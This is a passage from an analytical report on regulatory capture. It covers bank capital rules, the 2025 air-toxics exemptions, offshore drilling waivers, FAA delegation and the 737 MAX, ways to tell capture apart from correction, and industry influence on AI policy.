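The failures briefly made stricter regulation popular in Washington again, which fits Coffee's sine curve. In July 2023 Barr's Federal Reserve and two other agencies proposed new capital rules for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. The proposal would have brought in the last part of Basel III, the international standards that regulators drew up after 2008. It would also have required all these banks to count losses on bonds they were prepared to sell, which the 2019 rule had let most of them ignore.

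Regulators set capital requirements as a percentage of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. A $100 loan with a weight of 50 percent counts as $50, so a 10 percent requirement means the bank must fund at least $5 of the loan with capital. Regulators can tighten or relax the rules by changing either the weights or the percentage. They usually measure the effect on common equity tier 1, the most reliable form of capital, which consists mostly of common shares and retained profits.

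The agencies estimated that the 2023 proposal would raise this requirement by 16 percent across the affected companies, and by 19 percent for the largest banks alone, the figure news reports often use. Banks campaigned hard against it through television advertisements and comment letters, arguing that it would make loans more expensive. Members of both parties in Congress also objected. The law firm Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) attributes the proposal's failure to this widespread opposition. The proposal also differed significantly from the international standard it was supposed to implement, as the paper notes, so the banks had a serious argument against it in addition to their self-interest.

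In September 2024 Barr outlined a smaller version, with an increase of about 9 percent for the eight globally important banks. Banks between $100 billion and $250 billion would have been exempt from nearly everything except the requirement to count bond losses. The agencies never formally published this version. Barr stepped down as vice chair in early 2025 but stayed on as a governor, and Bowman became vice chair that June.

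The agencies published a new set of proposals on 19 March 2026 that would lower requirements instead.

| Version | Banks that would have to use the main new method | Estimated change in required capital |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 proposal | $100 billion and above | Up 16 percent overall, 19 percent for the largest |
| September 2024 outline | Mainly the largest banks | Up 9 percent for the eight globally important banks |
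| March 2026 proposals | $700 billion and above, or with large cross-border activity | Down 4.8 percent for the largest, 5.2 percent for mid-sized banks and 7.8 percent for smaller ones |

The 2026 figures come from Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* and cover the combined effect of several proposals. Roland (2026), in *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks*, notes that the 4.8 percent includes changes to stress tests that were still unfinished. The comparison with 2023 is therefore rough, but if a large bank's requirement was $100 billion, the 2023 proposal would have raised it to about $119 billion and the 2026 proposals would cut it to about $95 billion.

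The threshold for the main method rose sevenfold between the two formal proposals. According to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026), the new method would replace two parallel calculations for banks with at least $700 billion in assets. Smaller banks could choose to use it, so a bank the size of Silicon Valley Bank would not have to. A separate rule on trading losses would apply to any bank that trades enough, according to the law firm Debevoise (2026). For regional banks with between $100 billion and $700 billion in assets, the proposal on standard risk weights would by itself cut required capital by 3 percent, according to Covington's *Banking Agencies Propose Wide-Ranging Capital Reforms* (2026).

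The agencies defended the package as a way to match capital more closely to risk while keeping banks safe. They pointed out in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) that regulators had already increased capital substantially after the financial crisis. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve's board voted 6 to 1 to publish the proposals, with Barr opposed. Fitch, a credit rating agency, expected no sharp fall in capital soon but warned that gradual easing across several sets of rules could erode banks' safety margins over time, a risk that an estimate for any single proposal does not capture.

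By the end of the comment period in June, large banks were seeking further changes to a plan that already reduced their capital requirements, according to Reuters' *U.S. banks to make final push on capital rule changes* (2026). *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) describes a dispute among them over the extra capital that globally important banks must hold. Part of the formula divides a bank's short-term borrowing from financial markets by its risk-weighted assets, and the Federal Reserve proposed to drop the division. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported this, while JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America raised concerns, probably because they have large risk-weighted assets and the division makes their borrowing look smaller. Such disputes give regulators critical comments from people who understand the formula, but neither side has much reason to argue that all of these banks should hold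 more capital.

The Federal Reserve also changed its stress tests, another part of the post-2008 rules. On 30 September 2026 its board voted 6 to 1 to average the results over two years and to invite comments on the scenarios and models every year (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Averaging keeps one unusual result from sharply changing a bank's capital requirement, but it also delays the full effect of a bad result. Publishing the scenarios for comment lets outsiders catch mistakes such as the omission of rising interest rates in 2022. It also lets banks prepare for the test and argue for an easier one.

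Bowman has also cut the Federal Reserve's supervision division by about 30 percent. This is an awkward response to a review that blamed supervisors for the failure, although Starling complained of caution and unclear authority, not a shortage of staff. Examination teams must now report monthly to senior officials on any problem where they were unsure whether to act.

On 1 December 2026 Bowman told Congress that she expected the board to adopt the final capital rules before the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). She also described a plan to update the fixed dollar thresholds in the Federal Reserve's own rules every five years (EconoTimes, 2026, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*). Some of these thresholds had not changed in four decades, and she argued that they burden small banks whose risks have not grown. The thresholds in the tailoring rule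 are also due to change, and banks hope regulators will tie them to economic growth (Bautzer, 2026, *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman*).

Indexing the $50 billion threshold to economic growth would have removed one of the better complaints about it, and a published formula leaves less to lobby over than an occasional vote in Congress. If the economy grows by 5 percent a year in current dollars, a $100 billion threshold would rise to about $128 billion after five years, and a bank that grew at the same pace would stay under the same rules. Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size in two years, so indexing would not have kept it below the threshold for long. For a bank growing that fast, the time between crossing the threshold and facing the stricter rules matters more.

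## Waivers, delays and approval by the firm itself

In the solvent example, an official could excuse one operator from testing its gas detectors, give every operator two more years before the tests begin, or let the operators' own engineers certify that the detectors work. None of these decisions would change the text of the regulation, and officials sometimes have good reasons for each.

### The 2025 air-toxics exemptions

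In 2024 EPA finished tightening nine rules on hazardous air pollutants, including mercury and ethylene oxide, a cancer-causing gas that companies use to make plastics and sterilise medical equipment. The next administration decided to reconsider the rules. Under the Clean Air Act, a rule stays in force while EPA reconsiders it unless the agency suspends it, and a suspension for reconsideration can last no more than three months.

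The president can give firms much longer. Section 112(i)(4) of the Act allows the president to exempt a plant for up to two years if the president determines that the technology to meet the standard "is not available" and that the exemption is in the national security interests of the country. The president can renew the exemption any number of times, for up to two years each, and must report every exemption and renewal to Congress.

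On 12 March 2025 EPA asked plants under the nine rules to explain why they qualified for an exemption "while EPA reconsiders these rules" (EPA, *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information*). Plants could apply by email until 31 March. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group that sued to get the exemption requests, mapped more than 500 plants that EPA had invited to apply. Olalde (2026) reported in *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation’s Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules*, based on 3,000 pages of emails, that EPA's air-quality experts had no meaningful role in deciding which plants qualified.

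Some firms had contact with EPA before the public invitation or while it was considering requests. Records that the Environmental Defense Fund obtained list a 6 March meeting between "industry" and EPA's air office, with "Section 112" in the meeting's title. Talen Energy, whose Colstrip coal plant in Montana later received an exemption, met an EPA appointee several times that spring.

President Trump issued seven proclamations in 2025 exempting about 180 plants from air pollution rules, according to NRDC's *A Free Pass to Polluters*. NRDC, an environmental group that is suing over the exemptions, says no president had used this power in the 55 years since Congress created it. The proclamations covered 71 coal-fired power plants (about a third of the national total), 50 chemical plants (about a quarter), 40 commercial sterilisers (nearly half), one of the two primary copper smelters, and every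 coke plant and taconite iron-ore plant in the country. In July 2026 Trump exempted more chemical plants, days before they had to start meeting some of the requirements, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *Trump Administration Hands Out Unlawful Air Pollution Exemptions to More Petrochemical Facilities* (2026). Lipton and Joselow, in *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* (2026), count 202 exempted plants in 39 states and Puerto Rico by October. About 3.3 million people live within three miles of at least one of them.

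Many of these plants probably did not meet the first condition, that the technology was unavailable. Lipton and Joselow, who reviewed more than 10,000 pages of government documents, found that the equipment was readily accessible. According to NRDC's *Air Alliance Houston et al. v. Donald Trump et al*, EPA acknowledged in a 2025 proposal that all but one coal plant could meet the revised limits on arsenic and other toxic metals with existing controls. NRDC's *Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services v. Trump* points out that many of the requirements for chemical plants concerned working practices, such as checking for leaks more often. Such practices seem unlikely to depend on unavailable technology.

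The administration has a better argument on national security. Trump warned in *Regulatory Relief for Certain Stationary Sources to Promote American Chemical Manufacturing Security* that losing chemical production would weaken supply chains and increase dependence on foreign producers. A White House spokesperson told Grist that the exempted sterilisers treat critical medical equipment, and a shortage of sterile devices would harm patients. But this argument doesn't support all the exemptions. One of the exempted plants sterilises spices and nuts, according to NRDC's *CleanAIRE NC, et al. v. Trump, et al*. The law also requires that the necessary equipment be unavailable, so even a strong security argument does not excuse a plant that could have bought it.

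The coke plants, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking, are the clearest sign that the exemptions substituted for a postponement. According to a complaint published by Earthjustice, EPA extended the plants' deadlines, then withdrew the extension because it lacked evidence that they would have trouble complying. Six weeks later, Trump exempted all eleven. The complaint calls the exemption "a pretext" for a delay that Congress had prohibited.

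Exemptions can also reduce the information available to judge them. The exempted sterilisers can delay continuous emissions monitoring and quarterly reports, so people living nearby will know less about what they are breathing. In April 2026 an exempted steriliser near Richmond, Virginia, leaked 580 pounds of ethylene oxide, more than the 400 pounds its permit allows in a year. Lipton and Joselow attribute the leak to a faulty valve, and they report no evidence that the suspended rule would have prevented it.

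### What the courts have done

Twelve environmental groups sued over the coal exemptions in June 2025. Judge Paul Friedman paused the case that September because EPA was planning to repeal the underlying rule. The groups objected that EPA could "perpetually dodge review" this way, but Friedman refused to restart the case. EPA announced its final action in February 2026, the court stayed the case again in March, and the groups had won no relief by July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*. The exemptions covered the time EPA needed to change the rule, and no judge had ruled on whether they were lawful.

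Four other lawsuits concern the chemical plants, coke plants, taconite plants and sterilisers. A judge combined them in March 2026 to settle some preliminary questions. In their *Defendants’ Reply Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026), U.S. Justice Department lawyers argue that courts cannot review the exemptions at all. The Clean Air Act lists the EPA actions that people can challenge and does not mention the president's. The lawyers see Congress as the proper check because it receives a report on each exemption. If a court does review the exemptions, they say, it may ask only whether the president made the required determination, not whether the technology was really unavailable.

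The Department of Justice also describes the power as "a modest extension of time" that limits nobody's rights. That description fits a single plant waiting for equipment better than it fits a whole industry. If the courts accept the government's position, a president could exempt any plant by declaring that both conditions are met, and only Congress could object.

### The offshore well-control rule

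Regulators can also grant waivers before they permanently change a rule's text. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 workers. Its blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, had failed to seal the well. In 2016 the offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, issued a well-control rule with stricter requirements for preventers, inspections and monitoring.

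Offshore operators can ask the bureau to approve either an alternative method that is at least as safe as the one in the rule or a "departure", which excuses them from the requirement. Politico reported in 2019 that officials had granted nearly 1,700 waivers from the well-control rule. The total does not show how much protection was lost, because it includes both equally safe substitutes and outright exemptions. But so many exceptions to a new rule suggest either that the rule fitted offshore work badly or that officials were too willing to excuse firms from it.

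The bureau revised the rule in May 2019, two years after Trump ordered a review. By its own count, it left 274 of the 342 provisions unchanged, revised 68 and added 33. The 2016 rule had required operators to use bureau-approved organisations to check equipment. The revised rule let them use independent inspectors who did not need that approval. Some operators could also test their blowout preventers every 21 days instead of every 14 if they had an approved plan for monitoring the equipment.

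The bureau said it had compared the revision with more than 400 recommendations from reports on the disaster and found no conflict. This comparison is a better defence than the number of unchanged provisions. The bureau could have made a stronger case by publishing how often equipment failed under the waivers. Mine safety regulators had learned from their exceptions in this way. The bureau tightened parts of the well-control rule again in 2023, so the weakening was not permanent.

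### What a delay is worth

Postponing a deadline for a whole industry gives each firm the same relief as a temporary waiver, but nobody has to show that any particular plant needs it. The delay helps a firm most when the rule may change before the new deadline.

Suppose a hypothetical plant needs $50 million of equipment to comply with a rule, and its owner can earn 8 percent a year on unspent money. Paying two years later costs the equivalent of $50 million ÷ 1.08², or about $43 million today, so the delay saves about $7 million, plus two years of running costs. If there is also an even chance that the government will repeal the rule before then, the expected cost falls to about $21 million and the saving rises to about $29 million, most of which comes from the chance of never having to comply.

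A rival plant owner who bought equipment on time gets none of this and may decide to wait next time. Some delays are still necessary, for instance when suppliers cannot deliver enough equipment or a regulator has not finished its technical instructions. Legislators can also postpone deadlines they set themselves, as the EU did for parts of its AI Act ("The 2026 revision of the EU AI Act") and the US Congress did for Boeing in 2022.

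### Delegated certification and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft design meets its safety rules before airlines can fly it. The agency has long delegated much of the checking to engineers who work for the manufacturers. Under a 2005 rule, the FAA began to authorise whole organisations to do this work, so Boeing could choose and manage the employees who checked its designs on the FAA's behalf.

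The FAA would struggle to do this work alone. Daniel Elwell, then its acting head, told the Senate in 2019 that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. A manufacturer's engineers also know the design best. But the problems they have to report may cost their employer a great deal of money. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the engineers who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, according to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX.

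The 737 MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could automatically push the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157. In both cases false sensor readings had activated MCAS repeatedly.

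By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development without fully explaining the change to the FAA. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Delegation therefore seems to have contributed to the failure, along with Boeing's poor design and incomplete disclosure.

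Congress widened delegated certification in the FAA Reauthorization Act, which Trump signed on 5 October 2018. Boeing had lobbied for the changes, as Kitroeff and Gelles (2019) reported in *Before Deadly Crashes, Boeing Pushed for Law That Undercut Oversight*. The Act required the FAA to fully delegate the tasks listed in a manufacturer's approved manual unless the agency found that safety required a limit. Officials who wanted to keep control of a task therefore had to justify doing so, much as regulators did for the middle tier of banks under that year's banking law.

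The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, 19 months before Trump signed the 2018 law, so the law did not cause the crashes. But they are evidence about the delegation system that Congress expanded in that law. The first crash happened 24 days after the law took effect.

In December 2020 Congress reversed direction with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act required the FAA to approve the individual employees who would act for it. Before delegating work on critical design features, the FAA also had to review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots would react. Manufacturers had to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS.

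### The cockpit-alert deadline

The 2020 Act also barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after 27 December 2022 unless they had a modern crew-alerting system, which ranks warnings by urgency. The 737 does not have one. Boeing had expected to get its new variants, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, certified before the deadline, but it fell behind.

Boeing asked Congress for relief, arguing that pilots who moved between 737s with different cockpits might make mistakes. This was a serious safety argument, although the relief also saved Boeing an expensive redesign. Families of the crash victims and the union representing American Airlines pilots opposed the request.

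Congress lifted the deadline for the two variants in December 2022, on condition that Boeing add another source of data on the angle of the nose to the oncoming air and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Wrong readings of that angle had triggered MCAS. Within three years of the MAX 10's certification, airlines would also have to install both improvements on the 737 MAXs they were already flying.

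These conditions make the relief easier to defend than a simple postponement. The new law required safety improvements on the MAX 8s and MAX 9s already in service, which the original deadline would not have affected. Still, Boeing avoided installing the full alerting system, and Congress made the change in a large spending bill, so legislators never had to vote on it separately. Boeing also needed much more time than the first deadline had allowed, and the FAA had still not certified the MAX 7 or MAX 10 at the end of 2025.

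### Delegation after the reform

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Investigators found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the bolts meant to hold the panel in place. This was a manufacturing error, not a failure to check the design, but it renewed attention to how much the FAA relied on Boeing. In February 2024, a group of experts set up under the 2020 Act reported that Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit but that managers could still retaliate against the unit's members.

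The FAA has adjusted Boeing's authority one task at a time. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAXs, and in 2022 it did the same for 787s. In September 2025 it began to let Boeing issue some of them again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. This lets the FAA compare Boeing's inspectors with its own, because both groups should find about the same number of defects per week.

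In 2025 the FAA also renewed Boeing's general authorisation for three years, so Boeing employees were still doing certification work on the agency's behalf in 2026. The FAA at least writes the standards these employees apply, whereas AI developers mostly write their own safety frameworks ("American frontier AI laws and company safety frameworks").

### The case for waivers

*In Defense of Big Waiver* (2013), by the law professors David Barron and Todd Rakoff, argues for broad waiver powers. A small waiver spares an unusual case from a rule that does not suit it, while a "big waiver" lets an agency set aside major parts of a statute. Congress cannot foresee every problem and may be too divided to fix a statute later. A waiver power allows it to write specific requirements and let officials adapt them to new conditions. If officials refuse every waiver, the law produces more and more unreasonable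 results, and legislators may repeal it.

For example, the No Child Left Behind Act, an American education law, required states to make every pupil proficient in reading and mathematics by 2014, which no state was likely to achieve. Congress could not agree on a replacement, so the Department of Education waived the requirement for more than 40 states that agreed to other reforms. Critics objected that the department was using waivers to impose policies Congress had never passed. But the waivers freed schools in those states from pursuing an unrealistic target until Congress replaced the law in 2015.

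The air-toxics exemptions fit this defence poorly. Congress wrote section 112(i)(4) as a narrow waiver for plants that lacked the technology to comply, and Trump used it to exempt whole industries. The states had to accept reforms in return for their waivers and Boeing had to improve its existing aircraft, but the chemical plants only had to request an exemption. The exemptions also did not relieve pressure for repeal, because EPA was already reconsidering the rules.

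### What makes a waiver system safe

Waivers are safer when officials publish the request and their reasons before they decide. The FAA normally publishes a summary of a manufacturer's exemption request and invites comments. The manufacturer must explain why the exemption would not reduce safety or how it would provide equal safety. Boeing used this process to seek a temporary exemption for the MAX 7, whose engine covers could overheat and break if pilots left the anti-ice system running in dry air. Pilots and members of Congress could read the request and object to it. Boeing withdrew it in January 2024, a few weeks after the Alaska Airlines accident. By contrast, outsiders had to use public records requests and a lawsuit to see the air-toxics emails. An agency can protect firms' legitimate interest in trade secrets by removing them before it publishes its reasons.

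An expiry date helps only if officials have to justify each renewal. The president can renew air-toxics exemptions without limit, much as OSHA kept renewing its formaldehyde stay. A better system would require new evidence each time, including what the firm has done to comply since the last waiver. Reviewing that evidence would take staff time, and a firm with a real problem may face costly uncertainty as the expiry date approaches.

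A cap on how many products can be exempted stops officials from turning exceptions into the normal rule. American car regulators can exempt a manufacturer from a safety standard for up to two years if its vehicle is at least as safe overall, but for no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. Manufacturers can try out a new design under this limit, but to sell it widely they need a change in the standard. Any such cap is somewhat arbitrary, and firms can lobby to raise it. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised the limit to 100,000 for self-driving cars, but it never became law.

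If Congress had limited air-toxics exemptions to 10 percent of an industry, the president could have exempted only one of the eleven coke plants. To relieve the other ten, EPA would have had to change the rule through notice and comment and defend its reasons in court.

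## Telling capture from correction

A change that saves firms money may still be a good one. Legislators often write the first version of a safety rule before anyone knows what caused the disaster that prompted it, and nobody knows the full cost until firms have to comply. Regulators who never relaxed a rule would be ignoring what they had learned. But a firm that wants a weaker rule purely for its own benefit can make the same argument.

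### The case for revision as learning

In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014), Romano argues that Congress is almost certain to make mistakes when it responds to a financial crisis. Legislators who want to be re-elected must act before they understand what went wrong, so they tend to adopt proposals already drafted for a different problem. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, required auditors to report on companies' internal controls. Congress took this provision from a 1991 law on banks, and Romano says nobody considered whether it would suit public companies of every size.

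Leaving the details to regulators helps only if they have time to study them. Dodd-Frank called for 400 rules and 87 studies, and regulators had missed 104 deadlines by its first anniversary.

Mistakes in a statute are also hard to undo, because a repeal has to pass both chambers and overcome any presidential veto. Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from the auditors' report. Coffee cites the same episode as evidence that the system corrects excessive rules quickly. Romano replies that much of what regulators did in those eight years came after Congress had acted or threatened to act.

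Romano proposes a "sunset" provision, under which a crisis law expires after several years unless Congress votes to renew it. The law would state in advance how to judge its results, for instance by whether banks had become safer and whether small businesses were paying more for credit. A panel of outside experts, with the power to get information from agencies and firms, would then recommend renewal, revision or repeal. Congress would have to vote on the recommendation even if its committees preferred to ignore it.

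Coffee objects that the review would come after the public had lost interest, so the banks would dominate it. Romano answers that unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers lobby on financial rules all the time, that firms often disagree with each other, and that a vote in Congress attracts more press than an agency's decision. This answer is reasonable for finance but weaker for industrial safety, where the people at risk are often much less organised, as the lopsided contacts over EPA's air toxics rules suggest.

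A sunset also removes protection if Congress fails to agree on renewal. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, rejected sunsets for this reason and proposed that a programme continue unless Congress adopted a recommendation to change it. Romano would instead limit debate so that a minority could not block renewal.

The evidence on sunsets is thin. Romano acknowledges that studies are few and mostly qualitative. American states tried sunset reviews of their agencies in the 1970s. They kept most of the agencies, but several states gave up the reviews because legislators lacked the time. Kysar (2011) argues that temporary laws give interest groups more reason to pay for influence and seldom give legislators better information. Romano makes a good case for reviewing crisis laws on a schedule, but the case for letting them expire automatically is weaker, since a review can produce the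 same information while the protection stays in place.

Romano and Coffee also disagree about what usually happens to crisis laws. Romano (2024), in *Empirical Foundations of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, describes a ratchet, in which each crisis adds statutes to the existing ones. Coffee describes rules that weaken as attention fades. Both descriptions can fit the same law, because it may stay in force for decades while regulators weaken its requirements.

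### The standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss set out three things that a person alleging capture should show:

1. What the public interest required, stated so that others could prove the statement wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that public interest and towards the industry's interest.
3. Intentional action by the industry that was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

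In the solvent example, a critic might first propose that no more than one gas detector in 100 should be faulty at any time. Test records might show that the share rises to four in 100 when operators test every 90 days instead of every 30. Finally, letters might show that the operators knew this, lobbied for 90 days anyway, and changed the minds of officials who had planned to keep the old interval. Without the letters, the critic would have shown that the amendment was a mistake, but not that it was capture.

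Carpenter and Moss compare weak claims of capture to a murder case in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son. The argument makes the son a suspect, but no court should convict him on that alone. An 1892 letter that scholars have often quoted as proof that the railways captured the Interstate Commerce Commission has the same weakness. In it, Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the commission's abolition, because it would come to share the railways' views. The letter records Olney's prediction but contains no evidence of what the commission did.

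Looking at who gained from a decision can be just as misleading. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to expand the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, which protected existing stations from new competitors. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that a re-examination of the records found no sign that broadcasters had exerted improper influence, though many writers have treated the decision as a classic case of capture. Listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision because it kept costs down and protected reception quality.

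*Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter 2014) lists reasons other than capture why a decision may match an industry's wishes. For example, officials may be representing voters who agree with the industry, or the industry and the public may want the same thing. Investigators have to rule out such explanations, but they seldom can. The Civil Aeronautics Board is the U.S. case that comes closest to meeting the full standard, but even there Carpenter and Moss question the evidence that the airlines' actions caused the board's policies.

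The first requirement is difficult too, because people disagree about what the public interest is. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests judging it by the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This works well for the air-toxics exemptions, since the Clean Air Act allows them only where the necessary technology is unavailable. It does not work when Congress rewrites the statute, because the new text becomes the benchmark. Someone who suspects that an industry captured Congress needs another measure, such as an estimate of how many accidents the old rule would have prevented.

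### Eight warning signs

Evidence of intent is usually in private letters and emails, which outsiders may not see for years. Some signs of capture are visible much earlier and can help people decide which revisions to investigate. None proves capture, because each can also have an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | How to measure it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold moves without new data on risk | Compare the change with economic growth and with any new estimate of harm | The original figure was a guess |
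| An agency re-estimates costs but not benefits | List every cost and benefit in the old and new analyses, and note which ones changed or disappeared | Firms know their costs before anyone can count the accidents a rule has prevented |
| An agency changes a rule without notice | Compare how often it skips comment when weakening rules and when tightening them | The change was urgent or trivial |
| Waivers grow in number | Count waivers per firm each year, separating equally safe substitutes from outright exemptions | The rule does not suit new equipment |
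| An agency postpones a deadline repeatedly | Add up the extensions and compare the total with the time firms originally had | Suppliers or official instructions are late |
| New text matches one firm's request | Compare the old and new wording with the firm's letters and comments | The firm found a real error |
| Meeting logs are lopsided | Count meetings with each side, especially before the proposal | The firms have the data, or nobody else asked to meet |
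| Staff move between the agency and the firm | Trace the earlier and later jobs of the officials who worked on the change | Few other employers need their expertise |

A raw count means little without a comparison. Suppose an agency skips public comment for 60 percent of the amendments that weaken its rules. If it also skips comment for 60 percent of those that tighten them, it may just be in a hurry. If it skips comment for only 20 percent of the tightening amendments, it should have to explain the difference.

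Contact is especially hard to interpret when officials hear much more from industry than from others. Moss and Carpenter describe a theoretical analysis by the political scientist Nolan McCarty in which officials who sincerely pursue the public interest still depend on firms for specialised information. The results may favour the industry yet serve the public better than a ban or no regulation. *Regulatory capture and quality* presents a model in which an industry has a reason to produce useful information because it hopes to sway an official, so shielding the official from all influence could leave the public worse off. These mathematical models show that lopsided contact can have an innocent explanation, but they don't show how often it does.

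A sign may also be common in revisions that have nothing to do with capture. In an invented example, capture explains 100 of 1,000 weakening revisions, and a certain sign appears in 80 percent of those 100 and 40 percent of the other 900. The sign then appears in 80 captured revisions and 360 others, so a revision that has it is still only 18 percent likely to be a case of capture. A second sign with the same rates would raise the figure to 31 percent if the two signs were unrelated, but they are often related. An agency facing a tight deadline may skip public comment, rely on firms' cost figures and meet only with those firms, so all three signs together may be little stronger evidence of capture than one of them alone.

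The eight signs are leads for an investigator, not a validated test, because nobody has established the real rates. Carpenter wrote in ProMarket that society has failed to agree on the measurements, red flags and warning signs needed to identify capture. The closest research, on comments and meetings, links lobbying to changes in rules or share prices but does not show that the public lost anything. The evidence for matching text is weaker still. According to Tran and colleagues, computer analyses of large comment collections have found at best weak associations between what commenters request and what final rules contain.

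To validate the signs, researchers would need to compare how often each one appears in revisions already known to be captured and in revisions known not to be. But if capture isn't fully proven even at the Civil Aeronautics Board, they will have few confirmed cases. Carpenter thinks inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American agencies, could investigate because they have the power to trace an industry's influence, though they are already busy with other work. He is more cautious about universities, which increasingly depend on money from companies and governments.

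### The bank threshold and the train brakes

In 2018, Congress raised the bank threshold and the Department of Transportation repealed its train-brake requirement. Several of the signs fit each case only partly, and some are impossible to judge from the public evidence.

| Warning sign | Bank threshold | Train brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold moved without new risk data | Partly: growth justified about $69 billion, but the automatic rules now start at $250 billion | Does not apply |
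| Costs re-estimated but not benefits | Partly: the agencies' ten-year review mainly gathered complaints about cost, but Congress's budget office estimated the effect on bank failures | Partly: the analysis left out up to $117 million in avoided damage |
| Change made without notice | No: Congress debated it openly | No: Congress ordered the review, and the department announced the repeal nine months ahead |
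| Growing number of waivers | Does not apply | Unknown |
| Repeated postponement | No | No: the repeal came before the deadline |
| Text matching one firm's request | Weak: Silicon Valley Bank asked for a higher threshold, but so did many others | Does not apply: a repeal leaves no new wording to compare |
| Lopsided meeting logs | Probably: banks dominated regulators' meetings on Dodd-Frank as a whole | Unknown |
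| Staff moving between government and firms | Weak: Barney Frank joined a bank's board after leaving Congress | Unknown |

Regional banks publicly asked for the bank threshold to be raised, so the industry's intent and action are easy to show. Showing that the change went against the public interest is harder. A threshold of about $100 billion looks like a correction, because economic growth accounts for part of the increase and Tarullo had suggested that figure while he was a Federal Reserve governor.

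The case for capture is stronger for the relief given to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, especially after the Federal Reserve dropped a liquidity requirement that the 2018 Act did not tell it to drop. But it is uncertain how much the banks caused the change. Congress had made relief the default for these banks, and some legislators may have voted for the bill because of its popular consumer provisions. Weak corrosive capture plausibly explains the relief, but the evidence does not prove it.

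The train-brake repeal is easier to test because Congress set the benchmark, a comparison of the brake rule's costs and benefits. If the costs still exceed the benefits after counting the damage omitted from the analysis, the repeal was a correction, though the analysis was careless. If they don't, the department departed from the benchmark, and a critic would still have to show that the railways caused this. The railways' support for the repeal shows a motive but does not by itself establish capture.

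### Why AI makes the diagnosis harder

Early AI laws will probably need a lot of revision. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that officials who write rules for a new technology have to guess how it will develop, and may commit to an approach before the problems are clear. Dickinson would rely mostly on existing law on fraud, contracts and liability for harm instead of new AI statutes, but people who want such statutes can still accept that lawmakers will have to guess. For instance, a safety law that covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power will miss dangerous models once developers can build them with less.

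Rapid change in AI gives regulators good reasons to revise their rules, but it also gives companies a plausible argument for almost any revision they want. Officials may struggle to check that argument. Tran and colleagues point out that AI capabilities advance faster than evidence of their effects, that no single body can form an expert consensus, and that regulators rely on technical expertise that the regulated firms are often best placed to produce.

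Companies can use safety research to influence regulators. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) examines how model evaluations and alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as its developers intend) can redirect regulators' attention. A company's tests may be sound but cover only the risks it would prefer regulators to focus on.

Metcalf (2025, *AI & Society*) argues that AI safety regulation is particularly vulnerable to capture, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. Metcalf describes powerful incumbents exploiting safety rules for economic or political advantage, which is closer to entry-barrier capture than to corrosive capture.

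In earlier interviews for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, most experts did not think that the industry had already captured American AI policy, but most worried that capture could produce weak regulation or none at all. One described attempts to narrow the EU AI Act by raising its computing thresholds and widening its exemption for open-source models. The 17 interviews took place in January and February 2024, before the Act became law. The interviewees were two current or former congressional staff, five researchers, six people at American civil society organisations and four people at European think tanks. Wei, Ezell and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

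| How the industry exerts influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the policy agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing the information officials receive | 9 |
| The industry's high status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The interviewers showed each expert a list of possible channels, which may have led some to name channels they would not otherwise have thought of. The sample was small, and the researchers chose it partly for convenience. The counts record what these experts believed about a policy debate that was just beginning, so they are not evidence of how often companies weaken AI rules after adoption.

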